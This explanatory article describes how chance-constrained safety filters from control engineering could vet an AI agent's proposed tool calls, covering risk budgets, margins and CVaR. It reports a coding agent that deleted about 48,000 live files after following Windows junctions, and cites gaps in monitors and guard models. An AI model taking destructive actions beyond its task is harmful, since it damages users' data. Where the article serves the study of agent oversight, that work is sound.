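# Chance-constrained receding-horizon filtering of actions proposed by AI agents

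## What does it mean to filter an AI agent's actions by a limit on risk?

Chance-constrained receding-horizon filtering is a method from control engineering for supervising a machine while another controller steers it. Before each action runs, a component called a safety filter forecasts where the action would lead over the next several steps and calculates an upper bound on the probability of breaking a safety limit. The action goes ahead only if that bound is below a set value. At the next step, the filter makes a new forecast from the current situation. Engineers developed the method for physical systems such as vehicles and industrial plants. Researchers have recently begun trying it on AI agents, where the controller is a language model and the actions may be shell commands, emails or payments.

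### The agent's loop

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that works on a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other national cybersecurity agencies, defines agentic systems as those that rely on a model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

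An AI agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *How the agent loop works*, its documentation for the software that runs its Claude models as agents. The model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, then requests one or more tool calls. The surrounding software executes them and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits the code, then runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. A larger job can take dozens of calls.

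A tool call is only text, a proposed action, until the software executes it. Anthropic's software lets developers attach code that inspects, changes or blocks the call before execution, and a filter would run at this point.

Checking proposed actions one at a time can miss harm that results from a series of steps that each look harmless. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), an agent is told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it found to a working file and sends the summary. These are ordinary office tasks, but the message also contains the customers' raw data. OpenAI has warned that incidents may arise "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", in a passage quoted in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). A payment can also look harmless when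 checked alone. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a payment for the right amount that is unsafe because the user had authorised only a review. The guard models in that study, which are language models trained to flag unsafe material, recognised harmful content well above chance but did no better than chance on unsafe tool use.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also measured how many violations are missed when each action is judged without the earlier ones. They ran a Claude model through 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 runs for testing, 38 of which ended in a violation. A second language model, which judged each action with no memory of earlier ones, caught 20 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe runs. A monitor that tracked what the agent had already read and done caught 36 and wrongly flagged 4. The comparison favors the monitor, because most of the labels came from the same kind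 of rules that the monitor applies, and those rules could not detect whether an email's text had been cleaned of private data. Some of the judge's apparent misses may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Still, whether a message leaks anything depends on where its contents came from and who will receive it, and the history of the run contains much of that information.

### Planning ahead and replanning

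In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new state. The state is everything the model or filter represents about the world that matters for what can happen next.

A self-driving car might plan ten seconds ahead and replan every second. Its computer uses equations that predict the car's motion to choose ten settings for the brake, throttle and steering, one for each second, but applies only the first. A second later, the sensors show that the lorry in front has slowed more than expected. The computer discards the other nine settings and uses the new reading to work out ten more, which reach to the eleventh second. The number of future steps that a forecast covers is called its horizon. This horizon is called receding because the end of the forecast moves forward with each step.

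The filter computes ten settings but uses only the first, because whether the first is a good choice depends on what the car can still do afterwards. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 45 metres ahead, a two-second forecast predicts no crash at constant speed, since the car covers only 40 metres in that time. After one second at that speed, the wall is 25 metres away and the car can no longer stop before hitting it. A ten-second forecast would have predicted the crash while there was still room to brake.

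### A limit on the chance of failure

Forecasts are never exact, so a plan that runs close to a limit may end up crossing it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) points out that the most efficient plan usually runs along the edge of what the rules permit. For example, the shortest flight path around a storm skims it, and a small gust can push the aircraft in. A wider margin lowers the risk but lengthens the route, and it often cannot bring the risk to zero because a large enough gust always has some probability. The paper concludes that users must accept some risk and should be able to say how much. In its example, the passengers of a small aircraft accept a 1 percent chance of failing to keep to their itinerary, but only a 0.0001 percent chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm.

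A chance constraint is a requirement of this kind: the probability of breaking a limit must stay below a set value. It is joint if it covers all limits and steps together, which is how *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies it to a whole forecast:

Pr(all states in the horizon are safe) ≥ 1 − Δ

Here Pr is the probability given the current state and the planned actions, "safe" means within the designer's limits, and Δ is the maximum allowed probability of at least one failure during the horizon. If Δ = 0.01, the probability that the system stays within the limits throughout the horizon must be at least 99 percent.

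An individual chance constraint covers one limit at one step, such as requiring that the car have less than a 1 percent chance of being too close to the lorry in the fourth second. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) uses constraints of this form. Individual and joint constraints can differ a good deal in what they permit. If each of ten steps carries a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 percent when the failures always coincide and 10 percent when they never do. A passenger cares about the joint chance, but the individual chances are easier to compute. Engineers connect the two through risk allocation, which divides the total risk among steps and limits.

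Many planning methods instead assign a large penalty to failure and maximise the expected result. Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee any bound on the probability of failure, since a big enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

### The filter's loop

In ordinary MPC the planner chooses the action, while a safety filter checks an action that another controller or a person has proposed. The filter passes the action if it can show that the action is safe, and otherwise changes or replaces it. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) presents such a filter for controllers that learn by trial and error, whose inner workings are often too complicated to check directly. The paper adds that the filter could also be applied to a human driver's inputs, and compares it to the electronic stability control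 in cars.

Under their criterion, a proposed action is acceptable if it leads to a next state from which a backup controller can keep the system within its limits, with the required probability, for all future times. The backup may be poor at the task itself. For a car, it might simply brake. The filter therefore needs a much shorter forecast than the driver, since it only has to establish that the car can slow down safely, while the driver has to plan a comfortable and far-sighted ride.

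Carried over to an agent, with the customer-feedback task as the illustration, the loop runs as follows.

1. Read the state: which files the agent has opened, how sensitive they are, who is on the mailing list, what can still be undone.
2. Take the proposed action, here an email with an attachment, and hold it before it runs.
3. Forecast its consequences over the horizon, including whether a safe way out would remain afterwards.
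4. Bound the probability that any state in the forecast breaks a limit. An upper bound is enough, so the exact figure can stay unknown.
5. Approve the action if the bound is no greater than Δ. Otherwise alter it as little as possible, perhaps by removing the attachment, and check the altered version. If no alteration passes, use the fallback, a known course of action for such cases, such as saving the message as a draft and asking the user.
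6. Repeat from the state that actually results.

In Wabersich and colleagues' scheme, the filter stores a backup plan each time it approves an action. If it cannot certify the next proposal, it can continue with that plan. AI agents complicate this because they often respond to a refusal with another proposal, which the filter must also check. When Anthropic's software denies a tool call, for example, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach.

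### Classifiers and permission lists

Most existing guards for language models are classifiers, which attach a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to a piece of text or a single action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) criticize them for judging an output's content rather than its consequences, and for offering no way to recover. A classifier that detects danger can only block the action, which can itself be dangerous. In their example, an agent refuses to steer a car that is already speeding toward an obstacle. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could cause similar harm. Pandya and colleagues therefore define a safety filter by three parts: a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a rule for switching between the agent's action and the fallback. A classifier could serve as the monitor if its score reflected later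 consequences, but the filter would still need the other two parts.

Permission lists are simpler still. Anthropic's software lets a developer approve some tools in advance, block others outright, or allow only certain commands within a tool. These rules are predictable, take little compute and need no forecast. Their weakness is that they allow or block a command regardless of the system's state. SC Media UK (September 2026), in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment when it came across junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which that report draws on, says the agent was "allegedly"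 Anthropic's Claude Code.

A rule that permits deletion inside the test folder would allow this deletion with or without the junctions. A filter could do better, but only if its state representation included where the junctions led. A filter that missed this, as the agent did, would have predicted a harmless clean-up and approved it.

### Where the parts came from

The chance constraint came out of work on heating oil production. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, were scheduling production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team first modelled nature as an opponent in a game, then decided that an opponent who could foresee their plans was a poor model of the weather. Company policy was to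 meet all demand, but some winters would make that impossible, so they wanted a rule that would hold almost all the time. Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Forty years later, Schwarm and Nikolaou published a paper on chance-constrained MPC in a chemical engineering journal. *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (2014) cites that paper as one of its forerunners, and the wider field became known as stochastic MPC. Safety filters came from separate work on sets of states that a controller can guarantee a system never leaves. Wabersich and colleagues combined the two lines of work for learned controllers in 2019, and Pandya and colleagues applied the filter to language-model agents in 2025, though without an explicit chance constraint.

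### What a workable template must deliver

For the method to serve as a template for agents, it has to meet four requirements, the first of which is a usable model. Wabersich and colleagues start from equations of motion and assume that the model's error stays within a known set with a stated probability, which engineers can estimate from data on the car. Nobody has such equations for a company's file system, its mail server and the people who read the mail. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead use 60 possible states, defined by the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and how far its actions can be undone. A model that coarse is easy to compute with, but it omits details such as the text of an email.

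The filter also needs a fallback that works from whatever state the agent has reached. This is somewhat easier to provide for software than for cars, because an operator can often pause an agent or restore a saved copy, and Singapore AISI describes several proposals for "undo" and rollback mechanisms. But rollback can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email, so the filter has to recognise them before they happen, while the fallback is still useful.

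The risk figure has to correspond to how often failures actually occur. If Δ is one in a thousand, failures should occur in no more than about one in a thousand comparable forecasts. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, against 4 of 90 system administration runs. Those frequencies describe one model in simulated tasks that the experimenters wrote to contain opportunities for a leak. They are little help in estimating the risk from a bank's agent using different tools next month.

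Finally, the filter must not take too much computing time or disrupt too much safe work. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor looked up a precomputed probability in less than a thousandth of a millisecond, while calling a language model took about 0.6 seconds per step. A filter that simulated several possible futures with such a model would need many of those calls for each proposed action. The monitor also wrongly flagged 12 percent of the safe runs, which might be acceptable for an agent that handles payments but would probably be too many for one that people use all day to edit code.

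## How does a limit on the chance of failure become a rule that can be checked?

Control engineers usually bound the risk for a filter by converting the permitted probability of failure into a distance. They calculate how far the predicted path must stay from each limit to keep the risk of crossing it small enough, then check whether the path stays that far away. The conversion is exact for a single limit if the system is linear and the noise follows a bell curve. Several limits together require an approximation, and engineers must then decide how to divide the permitted risk among them.

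### A safety margin for one limit

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use the standard linear model:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

Here x_k is the state at step k, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and u_k is the control input, such as its acceleration. The fixed matrices A and B describe how the state changes on its own and in response to the input. The last term, w_k, is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and covariance Σ_w. A covariance matrix records how much each part of the state varies and how the parts vary together.

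In a linear system, Gaussian noise produces Gaussian states, so a mean x̄_k and a covariance Σ_k describe each future state completely:

x̄_{k+1} = A x̄_k + B u_k

Σ_{k+1} = A Σ_k Aᵀ + Σ_w

The inputs appear only in the equation for the mean, so engineers can calculate the uncertainty at every step before they choose a plan. The uncertainty usually grows, because each step adds another disturbance. Suppose a vehicle's current position is known exactly, and at each step an independent disturbance shifts it with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variances of independent disturbances add, so the standard deviation after k steps is 10√k cm, which is 20 cm after four steps and 30 cm after nine.

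Now add a limit, hᵀx ≤ g. The vector h picks out the quantity that matters, such as how far the vehicle has moved toward a wall, and g is the position of the wall. The quantity hᵀx_k is a single Gaussian number with mean hᵀx̄_k and standard deviation σ_k = √(hᵀΣ_k h). The chance constraint is

Pr(hᵀx_k ≤ g) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted risk for this limit at this step. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

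Φ((g − hᵀx̄_k) / σ_k) ≥ 1 − δ

and inverting Φ gives

hᵀx̄_k ≤ g − σ_k Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

The last line is a limit on the predicted mean and contains no probabilities. Engineers call this step constraint tightening, because it moves the limit inward by a margin of σ_k Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). For δ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the mean must stay at least 2.33 standard deviations from the wall. In the example, that distance is 23 cm after one step, 47 cm after four and 70 cm after nine.

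Under the Gaussian assumption, cutting δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only about doubles the margin, from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations, because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly. Engineers who know only the mean and variance of the noise can instead use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* takes this approach to controlling a fermentation process. The margin becomes √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, which is about 10 for a risk of 1 in 100 and 1,000 for 1 in a million. Very small risk figures therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

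Planning for future corrections can shrink the margins. Ono and colleagues' planner adds a term K(x_k − x̄_k) to the input at each step, which steers the vehicle back toward the planned path. The matrix A in the covariance equation then becomes A + BK, and a good choice of K stops the uncertainty from growing indefinitely. If each step corrected half of the accumulated error, the standard deviation in the example would level off just below 12 cm, and the 1 percent margin at 27 cm. A large error may require more thrust than the engine has, so the planner sets aside part of the permitted risk for that case. Planning with feedback improved the objective value in all 100 test problems but took about twice as long to compute.

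Some limits on AI agents, such as a spending cap, have the same form. A filter could predict the total bill and require the mean prediction to stay below the cap by a margin. With a ban on emailing customer records to outsiders, there is no distance from the limit to measure, so a filter would have to estimate the probability of a violation another way.

### One risk budget for many limits

A plan with ten steps and two limits has twenty constraints. Calculating the joint probability of breaking any of them means integrating a Gaussian distribution over many dimensions, which has no simple formula. Boole's inequality avoids the integral. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. If constraint i has a risk of at most δ_i, and

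δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n ≤ Δ

then the risk of breaking any constraint is at most Δ. Each δ_i becomes a margin through the formula above.

The inequality requires no assumptions about the distribution of the noise or whether the failures are independent, so it applies to software as well as to vehicles. If an agent has at most a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a file and at most a 0.5 percent chance of deleting one, the chance that it does either is at most 1 percent. The hard part with agents is establishing the two individual probabilities.

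The sum overstates the risk when failures tend to occur together. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes newer methods that avoid the inequality by adding information to the state, and extends them to problems with no final step. Most of the planners discussed below use the sum despite the overstatement, and are designed mainly to divide Δ well.

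How the allowed chance of failure is divided affects what the system can do. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent for the whole race. Driving close to the wall shortens the path on a bend but gives no advantage on a straight. A good driver therefore leaves a narrow margin at the bend and a wide one elsewhere.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares different ways of splitting the same risk budget across the steps of a small planning problem, using margins calibrated from prediction errors. Giving later steps more of the risk allowed an average input of 0.349, with an average probability of 1.74 percent of breaking the real limit. Giving earlier steps more reduced these figures to 0.237 and 0.25 percent, and an even split fell in between. Two filters could therefore enforce the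 same total Δ and still differ widely in what they permit.

### Moving risk to where it helps

A drone must stay on one side of a wall and, later in its flight, on one side of a power line. Its position has a standard deviation of σ = 1 metre at both places, and the total permitted risk is Δ = 0.02. An even split allows a risk of 0.01 at the wall and 0.01 at the power line, so the planned path must stay at least 2.33 metres from both. If the shortest such path passes the wall at exactly 2.33 metres but the power line at 4 metres, the real risk at the power line is only about 0.00003, and nearly all of its 0.01 goes unused.

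Giving a risk of 0.019 to the wall and 0.001 to the power line changes the margins to about 2.07 and 3.09 metres. The drone can fly about 25 cm closer to the wall, and the wider margin at the power line does not affect its route. The gain is small because there are only two limits. With 100 limits, an even split would give each a risk of 0.0002 and a margin of 3.54 metres. If only the wall affected the route, moving almost all the risk to the wall would cut its margin by nearly 1.5 metres.

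Ono and Williams's algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, makes such transfers automatically:

1. Divide Δ equally among all the constraints.
2. Calculate the margins and find the cheapest plan that respects them.
3. Identify the active constraints, where the plan runs right along the margin, and the inactive ones, where it has room to spare. Stop if all are active or all are inactive.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the risk that the plan really runs there and lower δ toward it. The new value is αδ + (1 − α) × (real risk), with α between 0 and 1.
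5. Share the freed risk equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once the cost barely changes from one round to the next.

With α = 0.1, one round changes the drone's risk allocation from an even split to roughly 0.019 and 0.001. Ono and Williams shifted risk more cautiously, starting with α = 0.7 and reducing it by 2 percent each round. The 2008 paper prints the stopping test the wrong way round, but *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) gives it correctly.

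The cost cannot rise from one round to the next. Step 4 narrows the range of permitted plans but still permits the current plan, because each reduced δ remains above the plan's actual risk. The current plan had the lowest cost in the wider range, so it also has the lowest cost in the narrower one. Step 5 then widens the range again, and the planner either keeps the current plan or finds one with a lower cost.

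Ono and Williams also prove that finding the best split is a convex problem if the cost function is convex and Δ is at most 0.5. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The condition on Δ comes from the margin formula. When δ is below 0.5, the margin for an average of two risks is smaller than the average of their margins. For example, 0.01 is the average of 0.019 and 0.001, and its margin of 2.33 is smaller than 2.58, the average of 2.07 and 3.09. A blend of two acceptable plans is therefore acceptable too. Above 0.5, a looser bound than almost anyone would want, this no longer holds, and the margin turns negative, which would let the planned path run on the wrong side of the limit.

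Even though the problem is convex, this algorithm can miss the best split, because it stops when every constraint is active, even if moving risk from one active constraint to another would still help. It still did well on 237 random problems with two limits and ten steps, where its plans had an average objective value of 0.091 (lower is better) and took a third of a second to compute. A standard optimisation method that is guaranteed to find the best split took 26 seconds and had reached only 0.098 when the experimenters stopped it after 300 rounds. An older and much more cautious approximation took 0.05 seconds, but its average objective value was almost four times as high.

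Later researchers have also tried to optimise the feedback matrix K together with the split of the risk. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras alternate between the two and apply the method to a spacecraft that must stay within another's line of sight while docking. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* argues that alternating may not converge even to a local optimum, and instead has the optimiser pick K from a list prepared in advance. Other designers still prefer an even split for its simplicity. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses one for the risk that the state leaves the region where a linear model is accurate. According to the paper, this is more cautious than necessary, but it saves one variable per step and keeps the problem convex. An even split may also suit a filter that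 has to answer before every action.

### Obstacles and schedules

The method described so far can't handle obstacles. A drone may pass to the left or the right of a tower, but the average of those two routes goes through the tower, so the problem is no longer convex. Ono and colleagues' p-Sulu Planner handles both obstacles and flexible schedules.

The planner's user describes a task as a set of regions to visit, time windows and risk bounds. In the paper's small-aircraft example, the plane leaves Provincetown, Massachusetts, and must reach a scenic area within 30 time units. It must stay there for 5 to 10 units, then land at Bedford within 60 units of departure. The passengers set one bound on the chance of missing the itinerary and another on the chance of entering a storm or no-fly zone. The planner divides each bound among the constraints it covers, then returns a schedule and a sequence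 of control inputs.

An aircraft is outside a rectangular obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the four sides. The planner therefore only needs to choose one side at each step and require the aircraft to be beyond it with the necessary probability. Once the planner has chosen a side for every step, the problem is convex again. But with ten steps and one rectangle, there are 4¹⁰ possible combinations of sides, more than a million.

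Branch and bound lets the planner skip most of these combinations. The planner fixes one choice at a time and solves an easier problem that ignores the constraints it has not yet decided on. Adding constraints can never lower the minimum objective value, so the easier problem's minimum is a lower bound for every way of completing those choices. If that bound is higher than the objective value of the best complete plan so far, the planner discards the whole branch. To compute the bounds quickly, it temporarily gives every constraint the entire Δ. The total then exceeds the allowed risk, but the margins are fixed, and the remaining problem is often a linear program that standard software solves fast. The planner enforces the real limit when it evaluates complete combinations.

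The same search finds the schedule. In an example from the paper, a vehicle must pass through point A at time 1, 2 or 3 and then reach region B. Passing A at time 1 is impossible. Passing it at time 2 allows arrival at time 4 with an objective value of 10, or at time 5 with a value of 8, where lower is better. For time 3, the easier problem gives a lower bound of 9, which is worse than 8, so the planner doesn't solve the full problem for that option.

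In simulated flights, Ono and colleagues limited the chance of using the wrong runway to 10 percent, of missing the sights to 10 percent, and of entering a no-fly zone to 0.01 percent. Their planner met all three limits in all three scenarios. Its predecessor Sulu, which ignores uncertainty, produced plans with a 23 to 37 percent chance of entering a no-fly zone. The safer plans scored somewhat higher on a measure of fuel use, which rose from 24.2 to 27.5 in one scenario.

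Planning took between one and six and a half minutes, acceptable before take-off but too slow for checking each action in flight. The time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019) cite this growth in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* as a reason for developing a different planner for robot arms. The p-Sulu Planner also checks the limits only at each time step, so a path can cut across the corner of an obstacle between two steps. A filter for AI agents would have a similar gap if it checked the state only between tool calls, because a single script can delete files and restore them before it returns.

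### Why limit the risk instead of penalising failure?

Ono and colleagues tested their claim that penalising failure cannot guarantee a bound on its probability. A vehicle had to cross a square from corner to corner in ten steps, with a smaller square obstacle placed at random. The planner minimised control effort plus a penalty for each step spent inside the obstacle. They ran the planner 100 times at each of three penalty values.

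| Penalty | Average path length | Lowest failure probability | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.122 |

At a penalty of 1, the vehicle always drove straight through the obstacle, because a detour would have added more to the planner's objective than the penalty did. At 10, the failure probability ranged from 0.096 to 1 depending on where the obstacle stood. Even at 100, the risk at the worst obstacle position was more than ten times the risk at the best. A penalty doesn't directly limit the chance of failure, because the risk the planner accepts also depends on how long the detour is. A planner with a chance constraint of 1 percent must keep the failure probability below 1 percent wherever the obstacle is, as long as its model of the noise is right.

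Three penalties are not many, and a user could adjust the penalty for each obstacle position until the risk came out at 1 percent. But that user would already be working to a probability limit, and would have to repeat the adjustment for every new problem. Ono and colleagues accept that penalties suit users who care more about the damage failures cause than about how often they happen. An AI agent's tasks vary even more than the obstacle's position did. A fixed penalty for leaking data would allow more risk on jobs where a careless shortcut saves more work, and the operator would not know in advance how much more.

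### When some failures are much worse than others

One weakness of a probability limit is that it counts every failure the same. Suppose an agent can clean up a disk in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of deleting live files by mistake, but one would delete 10 files and the other 48,000, as in the incident with the Windows folders. A limit on the probability of deleting any live file treats the two methods as equally safe. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions but fit poorly when the damage can vary widely.

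They favour measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α. Requiring VaR to be no higher than some limit is the same as imposing a chance constraint. At α = 0.01, both clean-up methods have a VaR of zero, because there is a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong. CVaR averages the loss over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, which gives 10 files for one method and 48,000 for the other. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) writes it as

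CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of E[z + max(Z − z, 0)/α]

where Z is the loss and E is the expected value.

CVaR is also more reliable than VaR when risks are combined. Suppose two independent tasks each have a 0.8 percent chance of losing 100 files. At α = 0.01 each task has a VaR of zero, but together they have a 1.6 percent chance of a loss, and their joint VaR is 100. A supervisor who checked the VaR of each task separately would see no risk in either. The CVaR is 80 for each task and about 101 for both together, so adding the separate figures gives 160, a cautious overestimate. The joint CVaR never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. VaR lacks this property, which Majumdar and Pavone include among six that a sensible measure of risk should have. They note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

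A constraint on CVaR can also replace a chance constraint. If the CVaR of the distance by which a plan oversteps a limit is at most zero, the probability of overstepping it is at most α. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes this as the tightest conservative convex approximation for a single constraint. A joint constraint may still need its risk divided as before. With Gaussian noise and α = 0.01, the substitution increases the safety margin from 2.33 to 2.67 standard deviations.

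If the only question is whether a failure happens, CVaR only makes the threshold stricter. If a failure scores 1, a success scores 0, and p is the probability of failure, then the CVaR is p/α for p up to α. Requiring it to be at most 0.5 with α = 0.02 is therefore the same as requiring p to be at most 0.01. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which presents a method for planning robot movements, derives this result and points out that the stricter threshold does provide more safety. An operator could get the same effect by choosing a smaller Δ.

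CVaR also takes a lot of data to estimate, since it depends on rare events. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* warns that if α times the number of samples is 1 or less, the estimate is the worst case in the sample and comes with no guarantee. At α = 0.001, a thousand simulated futures would be too few. Running a thousand one-step simulations one after another would take ten minutes at the 0.6 seconds per language-model call that Dhodapkar and Pishori measured.

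It is also hard to put every loss on one scale. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which works for the cost of repairing a car. An operator would find it much harder to say how many deleted files are as bad as one leaked medical record, and the CVaR limit would depend on the answer.

The p-Sulu Planner's separate budgets are a rougher solution that needs no common scale. An operator could allow an agent a 1 percent chance of a mistake that a backup can repair and a 0.001 percent chance of one that a backup can't. Within each class, the limit still wouldn't account for the size of the loss, so the operator might want a third class for deletions above, say, a thousand files.

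## How does a planner become a filter on someone else's actions?

Engineers turn a planner into a filter by changing what it minimises, from its own objective, such as fuel use or travel time, to the distance between the action it allows and the action another controller has proposed. The model, safety limits and receding horizon can stay the same.

### A different objective

Both programs choose a sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} over a horizon of N steps, subject to the same limits. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, describe a predictive safety filter as the special case of MPC in which the cost is

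J = ‖u_L − u₀‖²

Here u_L is the proposed input and ‖·‖ measures distance. The later inputs do not appear in the cost and are needed only to verify that a safe continuation exists.

In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and has a wall 45 metres ahead. The driver proposes to hold the speed for another second. A planner designed to stop as gently as possible would brake at a constant 4.4 from now on. A filter first tests the proposal and rejects it, because after that second the car would have 25 metres left and need 40 to stop. The filter then makes the smallest change that still allows a safe stop, braking at 3.6 for the first second and at the full 5 after that. If the wall were 65 metres away, the filter would pass the proposal unchanged, while the planner would already be braking.

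*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed this kind of filter for linear systems whose disturbances stay within a known bounded set. The 2019 scheme by Wabersich and colleagues replaces the absolute limits with chance constraints, so it can handle Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

### One certification cycle

The 2019 filter tracks two versions of the system. One is the real state x. The other is a nominal state z, which follows the linear model without any noise. As in Ono and colleagues' planner, a feedback term keeps the real system close to the nominal one:

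u_k = v_k + K(x_k − z_k)

where v_k is the nominal input. The gap between the two states, x_k − z_k, then stays within a region R_x with at least a chosen probability p_x at every step. Engineers call this region a tube, because it surrounds the nominal path and contains the likely trajectories.

At each step the filter solves the following problem:

minimise ‖u_L − v₀ − K(x − z₀)‖

subject to

- z_{i+1} = A z_i + B v_i
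- the tube around each z_i lies within the state limits
- each v_i leaves enough room within the input limits for the feedback term
- z_N lies in the terminal safe set Z_f
- z₀ is the current nominal state

The terminal safe set contains states from which a known control law keeps the system safe indefinitely. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Fix the first input of the plan to the proposed one.
2. Search for later inputs that keep the whole tube within the limits and bring the nominal path into Z_f.
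3. If they exist, approve the proposal and store the plan.
4. Otherwise, move the first input away from the proposal, but only as far as it takes to make such a plan possible, and apply that input instead.
5. Measure the new state, advance the nominal state by one step and start again.

In practice, a single optimisation covers the first four steps. If the minimum distance is zero, the proposal has passed. Under the scheme's assumptions, a permitted input always exists, because the filter can reuse the previous plan by dropping the input already used and adding one step of the terminal control law at the end.

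Most MPC schemes restart the forecast from the measured state at every step. Wabersich and colleagues instead carry the nominal state forward, so the measured state affects only the objective. This keeps the tube's probability valid, because that probability applies to a gap between the measured and nominal states that starts at zero and develops without resets. It also avoids a problem with restarting from the measured state, where one rare gust could push the system to a point from which no plan satisfies the constraints.

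### What the guarantee assumes

Wabersich and colleagues prove that the state stays within its limits with probability at least p_x at every future step, whatever inputs the other controller proposes. A similar bound p_u covers the input limits. The proof needs these conditions:

- The real system follows x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_θ + w_s, where w_θ is the model's error and w_s is noise. The real system may be nonlinear, but w_θ has to stay inside a known bounded set for all states, inputs and times together, with probability at least p_θ.
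- The noise w_s is independent from one step to the next and always has the same known distribution, which may be unbounded.
- A feedback matrix K exists that stabilises the linear model, and the engineers have computed tubes for the probabilities p_x and p_u.
- The engineers know a terminal set inside the tightened limits, and a control law that keeps the nominal state in that set without exceeding the tightened input limits.
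- The filter's problem has a solution at the start, when the nominal and real states coincide.

The probability p_θ describes a different kind of uncertainty from the noise. Engineers estimate the model from data before the run, and the error bound either holds or fails for the whole run. The error from an unlucky estimate therefore doesn't average out over many steps as gusts do. The scheme computes one region for the model error and another for the noise, then adds the regions and multiplies their probabilities. A 98 percent tube could combine a 99 percent region for each. Engineers may also divide the risk unevenly, which is another case of risk allocation.

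A tube has to contain every component of the state at once, so it is wider than the margin for a single limit. With Gaussian noise and a six-number state, a 99 percent tube extends 4.1 standard deviations from the path, compared with 2.33 for one limit. If the engineers know only the noise's variance, the tube extends about 24 standard deviations.

The guarantee also covers each step separately. If each of 60 steps has a 98 percent chance of avoiding failure, Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 120 percent on the chance of at least one failure, which is uninformative.

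### The simulated car

Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that was learning to follow a winding path along a narrow, straight road. The car had to stay within 1 metre of the centre line. Its controller used Bayesian optimisation, which tries parameter settings and uses the results to choose the next ones, but has no safety mechanism of its own. Each attempt lasted 60 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the filter looked 30 steps ahead. The terminal set was the centre of the road, with the car pointing straight ahead and not accelerating. From there the control law made no adjustments, and the car kept rolling along the road.

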